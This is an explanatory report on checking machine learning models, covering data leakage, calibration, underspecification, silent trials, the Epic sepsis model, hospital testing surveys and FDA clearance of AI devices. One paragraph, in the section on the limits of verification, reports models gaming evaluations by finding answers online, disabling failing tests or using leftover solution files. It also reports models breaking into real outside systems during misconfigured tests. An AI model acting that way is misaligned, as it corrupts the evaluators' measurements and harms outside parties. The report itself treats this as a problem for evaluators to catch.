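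One of the four papers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. After correction, the complex model's lead over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01. In the other three, the lead disappeared.

By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running tally, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers affected by leakage across 30 fields. The proportion affected ranged from 18 of 122 papers in a review of brain imaging to 156 of 171 in a review of legal research. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that received more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

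Leakage goes unnoticed this long partly because its symptoms resemble good performance. According to *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), it tends to show up as unusually high accuracy and a lack of confusion between categories, not as visible errors. Developers have less reason to look for a bug when a score is excellent than when it is poor.

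Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared the damage done by different kinds of leakage in 600 pairs of evaluations on eight datasets. Both runs in a pair used the same data, split and type of model, but one had a deliberate leak. Averaging outcomes by category before the split raised the AUC by 0.024, even though the category was random. The leak was worse with smaller categories. In a separate test with logistic regression, the rise was 0.059 with about two cases per category and 0.006 with fifty. Using the test answers to choose inputs added 0.019, and copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data added 0.015.

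Putting all the data on a common scale before splitting it, a mistake textbooks warn about prominently, made almost no difference in Sharma's runs or in Roth's much larger collection. Roth found far more inflation when developers used test scores to choose between models or random starting points. Either choice added about 0.04 to the AUC on average, and scores rose in 92% of datasets. The gain from choosing a lucky starting point vanished by about 5,000 cases.

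These averages don't show that any particular leak is harmless. Filling in missing values before the split was nearly harmless in Sharma's experiment, which used simple medians and ignored the outcome. But mistakes in filling in missing values invalidated three of the four civil-war papers.

Sharma's remedy is to split the data first, then run every step that learns from data on the training part alone. But someone still has to decide how to split. If a hospital wants a model for new patients, each patient's records must all go on the same side of the split. If it wants to predict next year's cases, the test cases must be later than the training cases. A random split mixes past and future, and Roth found that this inflated the AUC by an average of 0.023 on datasets with genuine dates. A reviewer who sees only results from random splits can't detect this inflation.

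### Rerunning the evaluation

In an independent rerun, someone other than the developer repeats the evaluation from the data to the final score. Kapoor and Narayanan could find the errors in the civil-war papers only by using the code. They have since proposed a 21-question information sheet in which developers must argue that their results are free of leakage. A reviewer can challenge a false answer more easily than a missing one, but can't confirm any answer without the code and data.

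Rerunning the code on the same data will reproduce the leak, so the reviewer also has to read the code or write the evaluation from scratch.

Arithmetic alone can sometimes show that a reported score is wrong. With 40 test cases, accuracy can only be a multiple of 2.5%, so a reported accuracy of 86% must be a mistake. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier audit, focused on medical images, that found inconsistent performance figures in about 30 of 100 highly cited papers.

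For language models, NAAIMES tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider serving it, the exact code version and all settings, and to keep complete logs of inputs and outputs. They should also compare early results with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean that the evaluation has a bug or that the provider is serving a compressed version of the model, and someone has to investigate which.

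Evaluators of language models often reword questions until a model does its best. NAAIMES warns that doing this on the questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. This causes the same kind of leakage that Roth measured, because the evaluator keeps whatever wording happened to work on the test. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the other 20–30% unseen for the final score.

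### Subgroups and calibration

Someone must choose the subgroups before reviewers can score them separately. Using too few groups can hide a problem, but using too many leaves few cases in each. One skin-disease test set used by D'Amour and colleagues had 2,619 pictures of one skin type and only 109 of a darker one. If a model is right about 70% of the time, its score on 109 pictures can vary by about 9 percentage points either way by chance. The FDA includes error analysis in its verification and validation phase, and reviewers who read through a model's mistakes may notice a group that nobody had thought to list.

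Subgroups also matter when a buyer compares suppliers that used different test sets. Suppose Supplier A's model is right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and Supplier B's is right on 95% and 60%. If A tested 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, while B tested 100 easy and 900 hard, A's model would score 86% overall and B's 63.5%, even though B's is better on both kinds of case. Maghool and Ceravolo warn about this reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

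A model that gives probabilities is well calibrated if about 70% of the cases to which it assigns a 70% probability turn out positive, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, a reviewer groups cases by predicted probability and counts the positive cases in each group. Of 200 patients with a predicted risk of about 70%, about 140 should have the disease. If only 100 do, the model overestimates the risk, perhaps because the disease was more common in its training data.

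A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If a programmer halved every probability, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a true risk of 70% would appear to have a risk of 35%. The effect of such errors depends on how people use the probabilities. If a clinic refers everyone above 50% to a specialist, an error changes the referral only when it moves a patient across that threshold, such as from 45% to 55% but not from 80% to 90%.

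### Altered inputs and models with equal scores

A reviewer can also change an input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should. For example, brightening a photograph slightly should not change the diagnosis. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes a study in which researchers gave the language model GPT-4 pairs of clinical cases that differed only in the patient's gender or race. In 37% of the pairs, the model suggested a different diagnosis or treatment. A doctor would have to judge which differences were wrong, since some diseases are more common in one sex.

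Biecek and Samek also recommend looking for changes that users have a reason to make, such as understating their mileage to get cheaper insurance. Such cases can be rare in the training data but common once people know that a model sets the price.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network 50 times, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. On ordinary photographs, the 50 models had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

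They found similar differences in models meant for real use. Two models for diabetic eye disease had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in their training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. Language models that scored almost equally well at judging whether sentences had similar meanings differed greatly in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The evidence on skin disease was weaker. Accuracy on some skin types varied between retrained models, but chance could explain most of this.

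D'Amour and colleagues call the problem underspecification. Many models fit the training data and score equally well on the test, and which one training produces is more or less arbitrary. A shortcut that improves the fit to the data is a different problem, because every retrained model would tend to learn it. The remedy for underspecification is to specify the required behaviour and test for it directly, for instance by setting a minimum accuracy for each type of camera.

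A verification result therefore applies only to the trained model that the reviewers checked. If a developer retrains the model, even with the same code and data, the reviewers should repeat the checks. The experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, but the problem did not go away as model size increased within the range tested. A larger image model was right 86.2% of the time on ordinary photographs, but its retrained versions varied 19 times as much when the researchers reduced the contrast.

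### The limits of verification

For some conventional programs, engineers can prove mathematically that the program meets its specification for every permitted input. This is called formal verification, and NIST's outline says it is "not generally achievable" for large models. (Software can check a mathematical proof that a model writes, but that verifies only the proof.) One difficulty is scale. Even a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10<sup>1,888</sup> possible versions. Nobody can test them all, and the mathematics needed to cover them together becomes unmanageable for large networks. A proof also needs a mathematical specification, and nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a diseased eye.

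Tests can make serious failures less likely, but they can't rule them out. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Reviewers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower that limit to 0.1%. Even then, the result applies only to cases like the ones they tested.

The test set-up needs verifying too. NAAIMES warns that models may reach a high score by finding the answers online, disabling a failing test or using a solution file left in the test environment. It recommends small trial runs and reading transcripts of what the model did, because a summary score doesn't show how the model achieved it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reported four incidents in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during evaluations that a misconfiguration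 had connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026).

None of these checks will reliably expose a wrong specification, because reviewers use the specification to decide what counts as a pass. If it requires the model to match the clinic's records, a model can pass while missing half the patients in need in one group, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. The eye clinic could make a simpler mistake, because its specification covers photographs from its own cameras, but the nurses may be planning to use their phones on home visits.

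## Validation: testing a model in the setting where it will be used

A model that passes every check on photographs from an eye clinic's own cameras may still fail on pictures from a nurse's phone. Something similar happened to Google Health's system for diabetic eye disease, which nobody had tested under the conditions of working clinics beforehand. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system was very accurate on stored images, but that the conditions for taking photographs and the pace of work in clinics made it less usable.

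Settings differ in the share of assessed people who are ill, as well as in equipment and routines. A difference in that share alone can change how often the same model is right.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alert

Suppose a model raises an alert when it classifies a patient as ill. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all patients who are ill. A nurse who receives an alert wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct.

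Take a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and use it on 1,000 patients in each of two wards.

| | Specialist ward | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 5% |
| Ill patients | 200 | 50 |
| Ill patients flagged (80%) | 160 | 40 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 950 |
| Healthy patients flagged (10%) | 80 | 95 |
| All alerts | 240 | 135 |
| Positive predictive value | 160 / 240 = 67% | 40 / 135 = 30% |

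With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The model is the same in both wards, but on the general ward seven in ten alerts are false because there are many more healthy patients to flag by mistake. The model is correct for 98.8% of the patients it doesn't flag there, but a model that never raised an alert would be correct for 95% of patients on that ward.

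A buyer can do this calculation before signing a contract, using the supplier's figures and the local prevalence. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises radiology departments to estimate local prevalence and to test AI tools on local images even when the product has a CE mark, which shows that it meets EU requirements. The calculation isn't enough on its own because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting. They often change, for example when patients without the illness have other conditions that resemble it.

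### Evidence from weakest to strongest

Developers can easily test a model on held-out data from the same source as the training data, because they already have it, but the source's faults also affect the score.

External validation uses data from another place, time or population. It can reveal a shortcut the model has learned, such as recognising the hospital from a metal token in an X-ray. Researchers have to get access to the other records and establish the right answers in them, but they don't have to wait for new patients. However, stored records are usually tidier than live ones. For example, the result of a blood test recorded as taken at nine may not have reached the computer until eleven.

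In a silent trial, the model can use only the data that has arrived at the moment of prediction. The organisation has to connect the model to its live systems and then wait, often for months, to learn what happened to the patients. Since nobody acts on the outputs, a failure harms no one, but the trial also can't show what staff would do with them.

Only a prospective study of decisions and outcomes can show whether using the system helps. The best design is a randomised trial, which assigns the system at random so that other differences between the groups tend to even out. Reinke and colleagues describe such a trial of software that marks possible growths during bowel examinations. The software had done well on measures of detection, but doctors who used it in community practice found no more of the growths that matter. They found more irrelevant ones, and the examinations took longer.

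Randomised trials are expensive, and *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials to learn as much as possible before starting one. Randomised trials of AI in clinical practice are also fairly rare. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86, of which 81% had positive results. The true success rate is probably lower, since researchers are less likely to publish disappointing trials.

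Studies without randomisation cost less but are harder to interpret. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes one such study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, covering 6,877 patients in five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment. But clinicians may confirm alerts faster for some kinds of patient than others, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference.

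This ranking assumes that outcomes are measured equally well at each level, because even a silent trial can't detect bias in its own labels.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the signs are often unclear as it develops. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

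Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from national surveillance criteria and from diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

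The model's AUC was 0.63. Michigan Medicine had set its alert threshold at a score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). The 843 cases it caught were 12% of the stays with alerts, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the 843 received antibiotics promptly anyway. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive prompt antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with alerts.

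Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before going live. It argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one to reduce false alarms. Epic also pointed out that the model could have helped the 183 patients whose treatment was late, and it rejected the complaint that the model was secret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company as saying that administrators at its customers can see the full formula and inputs.

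Epic was right that the best threshold depends on who receives the alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 67% of cases. The AUC would still have been 0.63, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

Most of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently and dated its onset differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learnt to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team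 left out scores that came after a clinician had acted, because an alert is of little use by then.

The original model also had antibiotics among its inputs. This resembles the leak in the blood-pressure model that used patients' drugs as an input, because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics and the order raises the score. A later Michigan study measured how much the model depended on such clues, using the scores it had already given to 77,000 adults in hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, when the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment began.

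*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in outside evaluations of the original model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that compared nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters, to find out why performance varied. Performance seems to depend on how sick a hospital's patients are and how common sepsis is among them, so a hospital couldn't use the vendor's figure or Michigan's to tell how the model would perform on its own wards.

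Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company changed its definition of sepsis to the international consensus definition. Hospitals can also train the new model on their own records, which addresses the differences between sites.

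Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new version of Epic's model in live use across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They ran the original model in the background for comparison. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were a fair guide. The new model did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

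The model still produced many false alarms. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, and between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis. These figures treat a whole hospital stay as one prediction. The researchers also judged each score by whether sepsis began within the next 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

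The new model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The consensus definition requires that someone ordered antibiotics and a test for infection, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed is labeled as not having sepsis. Comparing the model's predictions with these labels therefore can't show whether it finds the cases that doctors miss altogether.

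In August 2025 Epic said that 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

### How a silent trial works

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, ran a silent trial of the new Epic model before considering whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 of the system's past encounters and then froze it. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult in nine hospitals every 15 minutes, but clinicians couldn't see the scores. Afterwards the researchers extracted the outcomes from the records, confirmed by hand that the extraction was right for 35 patients, and compared the outcomes with the scores.

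They did this for 198,494 encounters and three standard definitions of sepsis. The last column of the table uses a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition of sepsis | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| International consensus (used in training) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| US public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

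The quality-reporting definition gives the highest AUC, but only 6.8% of its alerts are correct, largely because few patients meet the definition. Prevalence affects how likely an alert is to be correct, even when the patients are the same and only the definition changes.

The mix of patients also raised the overall AUC. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and they are fairly easy to tell from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the consensus definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. It also fell to 0.75 when the researchers excluded scores generated after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Excluding scores generated after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference, so the new model relies much less on treatment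 orders than the old one did.

Other silent trials have exposed failures. *The silent trial* (2022) tested a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients in the trial, no better than chance. These patients differed from the development group in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial patients. Without the trial, doctors would have received random advice from a model with a reported AUC of 0.90.

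Language models can also do worse on live data. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that reads doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The researchers measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a system finds most cases and raises few false alarms. On 263 stored notes, the agents scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. Over three months of silent running on 884 new notes, the comparable score, which combines several yes/no judgements about current side effects, was 0.72. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of cases.

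Sometimes an organisation has to change a model to run it on live systems. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (2026) tested a model that predicts deaths after surgery. The version that the hospital could connect to its records used 32 inputs and had an AUC of 0.874, while a fuller version with 58 inputs had an AUC of 0.925. A hospital that relied on the fuller version's test results would have overestimated the performance of the version it was using.

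Silent trials differ in how closely they examine subgroups and users. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) treats checking for bias across demographic and other groups as a core requirement at this stage, along with testing difficult inputs such as scans distorted by metal implants. Dutta and colleagues reported results by sex, race, ethnicity, urgency and type of hospital, but even with nearly 200,000 encounters, some groups were too small to assess reliably. The 1,397 obstetric admissions included only one case of sepsis under the consensus definition, so the trial provides almost no evidence of how well the model works for pregnant women.

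Dutta and colleagues did not test how clinicians would respond to the alerts. The kidney model team did ask about people's attitudes. It found that patients didn't know how doctors would use the model in their care, and redesigned the display as a result.

Gallifant and colleagues also ran a randomised study after the silent trial. Seventeen research staff reviewed notes with and without the agents' suggestions. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and staff agreed with each other far more often about how severe a side effect was, but their overall accuracy on severity barely changed. People who see the same suggestion tend to agree whether or not it is right, so their agreement is weak evidence of quality.

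### Validation practice in surgical AI

Reinke and colleagues show how research papers can make a validation look more convincing than it is. They examine AI that analyses video of surgery, for example to outline the instruments or recognise the stage of the operation. They consulted 92 experts from 68 institutions over several rounds and listed 18 common pitfalls in data, choice of measures and reporting.

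They then reviewed all 46 papers on surgical AI from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. The median test set had 22 videos. Only 47% of the papers clearly stated that the developers had kept a test set untouched until the end, and 80% didn't make clear whether anyone had considered clinical relevance when choosing the measures. Just one paper gave confidence intervals, the usual way of showing how uncertain a score is. A simpler review of 89 papers from the 2025 conference found no general improvement, and the share that didn't make clear whether the test set was untouched had risen from 37% to 74%. Only one person did the second review, so small differences between the years mean little.

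The experiments show why these omissions matter. One test set contained 2,231 frames from ten operations. Developers often treat such frames as independent cases, although frames from one operation share a patient, a surgeon and a camera. When the researchers allowed for this, the range of uncertainty became 2.3 times as wide for outlining instruments and, in another dataset, up to 13.3 times as wide for recognising surgical actions. Testing a model on thousands of frames from a few operations may therefore provide little evidence of how it will perform on a new patient.

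Averages also hid failures at difficult moments. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the software's outline matched the true one, the median score dropped by 0.34 when instruments crossed. The choice of best program also depended on how the researchers combined the results by frame, operation or stage of surgery. They tried six methods, and the program that ranked first under the usual one lost first place under four of the others and tied for it under the fifth. A hospital could therefore buy the wrong product even if all the measurements were correct.

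Reinke and colleagues recommend choosing the data split, thresholds and method of averaging before seeing any results, and tying each threshold to a clinical action. They also advise deciding in advance which failures would rule out deployment, however good the average result is. These recommendations come from expert consensus, and nobody has yet shown that following them leads to safer surgery.

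### Can small organisations afford it?

Local validation takes time and skilled staff. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), an evaluation of a programme covering much of the National Health Service (NHS) in England, found that even choosing the tools and preparing to use them required a lot of both. Delay can also harm patients, because if a sepsis model works, they miss its benefits during every month of silent running.

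Small organisations also have too few cases, which money doesn't solve. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 246 ill patients. At 5% prevalence, that means following about 4,900 people. The Mass General Brigham trial included two small rural hospitals, which together had 102 cases of sepsis in over five months by the consensus definition and 19 by the quality-reporting definition. With 19 cases, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way.

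A rough check needs much less data and would still catch the worst failures. About 61 ill patients are enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and a model that misses two-thirds of cases would stand out with far fewer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a six-month silent trial at a London children's hospital with 1,052 admissions. Silent trials can also be simpler to approve. In an NHS trial of chest X-ray software, local managers could treat silent running as a service evaluation because it left patients' care unchanged, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026).

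Small hospitals could also share the work of testing. In the four-site study of the new Epic model, each health system ran the same analysis on its own records and the researchers pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. A shared testing service could work the same way, with one central team writing the analysis for many small hospitals. The hospitals would split the cost of expertise and combine their cases. But the sites in that study needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of sepsis cases, so a small hospital couldn't rely on a pooled result to set its own threshold.

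Developers could also take on some of the burden. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study urged health systems to employ data scientists who can test models locally, but warned that more complex models may be too hard for hospitals to validate. Developers would then have to publish the inputs, performance and test settings, or provide code and data on request.

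In a staged release, an organisation starts with a silent period or a pilot and extends the system only if the results hold up. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) recommends a pilot on the department's own cases to assess accuracy, usability and impact, followed by continuous monitoring after release. Staged release lets some patients benefit sooner and limits the number a bad model can affect. The silent stage has to come first because it is hard to return to later. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic models silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts and couldn't turn them off.

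## How often AI systems go into use without validation

In US health care, researchers can use two sources to measure how often AI systems go into use without validation. The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about the predictive models they use, and the FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, which researchers can compare with records of trials and recalls. The results don't apply to lenders, employers or public agencies, which follow different rules and have different reasons to test.

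### What hospitals report

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, by Paige Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, January 2025), analysed the 2023 survey. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 2,425 acute-care hospitals took part and about 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. About a quarter of participating hospitals (39% of 65%) were therefore using models without this accuracy evaluation, and more than a third without the bias evaluation.

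Most of these hospitals had done some testing. The survey asked what share of their models they had evaluated, and Nong's percentages closely match those that *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives for hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. Including hospitals that had tested only some or a few raises the 2023 figures to about 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias.

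Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals that had tested most or all of their models had risen by the 2024 survey, from 62.6% to 70.7% for accuracy and from 45% to 56.9% for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports slightly lower figures for 2024, probably in part because it also counts hospitals whose models run outside the electronic records system. Among hospitals with predictive models, 46.7% did accuracy testing, bias testing and monitoring after release for most of their models, and 32.6% did none of the three for most of them.

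In 2024, 82% of hospitals said they had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that had tested none. The "don't know" answers are worrying because the form was supposed to be filled in by the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger systems. A year earlier the figures were 44% and 66%, so the national improvement came from the larger systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was also more common in hospitals with higher profit margins and in those that had built their own models. Nong's team thinks hospitals that build models test more because building and testing take similar skills. A small hospital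 that buys a finished product is less likely to have those skills, and its patients may also differ more from the ones the developer had in mind.

Hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risks were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong's team suspects that hospitals wrongly see administrative models as low-risk. The biased health-cost software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied supports this view, since it was used for this kind of outpatient work. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other explanations from Nong's team, including cost, a lack of technical staff or financial incentives, and a belief that testing isn't required.

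These surveys probably make validation look more common than it is. Hospitals reported on themselves, and the form didn't define an adequate evaluation, so a six-month silent trial and a few hours of checks in a spreadsheet could both count. The questions on accuracy and bias also didn't cover when the evaluation took place, so a hospital that first tested a model a year after switching it on could truthfully report that it had evaluated it. Data from anywhere in the hospital's health system counted too, so a rural hospital could answer yes based on a test on city patients.

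Only about half of hospitals answered the survey in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that those that didn't were smaller, more rural and less likely to belong to a system, and such hospitals test less. The researchers gave more weight to answers from similar hospitals to compensate. This corrects for size and location, but not for hospitals that didn't answer because they had little testing to report. The analyses also use the same surveys, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

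AI use in hospitals is growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of 2,203 hospitals used AI in 2025. Some hospitals added newer models despite weak testing of older ones. Everson and colleagues found that, of the hospitals that did none of the three kinds of evaluation for most of their predictive models in 2024, 28% already had a language model in their records system and another 19% planned to add one within a year.

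### Clearance by similarity

For most AI medical devices, US rules don't require anyone to test the product on patients before it goes on sale, though a hospital might reasonably expect this. Manufacturers usually use a route called 510(k) clearance, in which they choose a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it, meaning similar in purpose and technology. They have to do some testing, but not a clinical trial.

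*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 and found that 877 of them (97%) came through the 510(k) route. Another 22 used the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with no predicate, where the manufacturer has to show safety and effectiveness without relying on comparison with an existing device. Only two went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence.

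Clearance by similarity has a sensible case behind it. If a new program measures the same thing as an established one, in the same kind of patient and by a similar method, another trial would cost a lot and might teach doctors little. Windecker and colleagues accept that some products need no clinical study, such as software that generates work lists for radiologists. Even critics of the route admit that trials of AI are hard to run. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, note that researchers have to connect the software to different hospitals' records and train the staff, and that the version being tested may be obsolete before the trial ends. The FDA can also see data that manufacturers never publish, and it collects reports of malfunctions after release.

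However, the argument works only if somebody validated the predicate and the new device is similar to it in the ways that matter. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, many predicates never had a rigorous clinical test, so a new device can inherit a gap in the evidence from an older one and pass it on to the next. The rules also allow predicates that their makers have voluntarily recalled.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose reviewers accept a new device as equivalent if the share of cases it finds is at most 2 percentage points below its predicate's. If the original device finds 90% of cases and each of five successors is compared with the one before it, the last could find only 80%, even though every device met the standard.

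Similar design predicts similar behavior less reliably for learned models than for most equipment. Two scalpels of the same shape and steel will cut in much the same way, but in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, models with the same design and training data behaved differently. A manufacturer that matches only a predicate's purpose and general method therefore has even weaker evidence of how its own model will behave.

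Many manufacturers carry out clinical studies, but the public documents often include little detail about them. Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, 505 (56%) had a reported clinical performance study. Another 218 (24%) had an explicit statement that no study had been done, and the other 180 had no information either way. For about half of the 505, the study design was unclear from the documents. Only 41 had a prospective study without randomisation, and 12 had a randomised one. The documents included sensitivity for 183 of the 505, results by sex for 145 and results by age group for 117.

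For most products, a hospital would therefore lack the figures it needs to calculate positive predictive value as described earlier. The researchers looked only at the FDA's website, so some of the missing figures may be in journals or the manufacturers' files.

### What "3 of 1,357" counts

The title of Abulibdeh and colleagues' paper gives the most striking figure on missing validation. They started with all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They used software to search the FDA's summary pages for links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, then checked by hand what each linked trial had measured. They also searched a database of medical papers.

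Thirty-four devices (2.5%) had a linked trial. Twelve had results on the register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. For 28 of the 34, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect indicator, such as a physiological measurement. Three more trials mainly measured processes, such as how efficiently staff worked. The other three mainly measured outcomes patients would notice directly, such as death, serious illness, readmission or quality of life.

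The "3" is therefore the number of devices with a registered trial that the FDA page linked to and that had a patient outcome as its main measure. A good trial that failed any of these conditions wouldn't count. The researchers acknowledge that they did not search systematically for unregistered studies and couldn't open every FDA summary in full.

The two teams' results suggest that their searches missed many studies. Windecker and colleagues found 53 devices with prospective studies, including randomised ones, on an earlier and shorter version of the same list. Abulibdeh and colleagues found 34 devices with registered trials of any kind, and classed four of those trials as retrospective. The true number of devices tested on patient outcomes is probably higher than three, but nothing in either study suggests that it is a large share of the 1,357.

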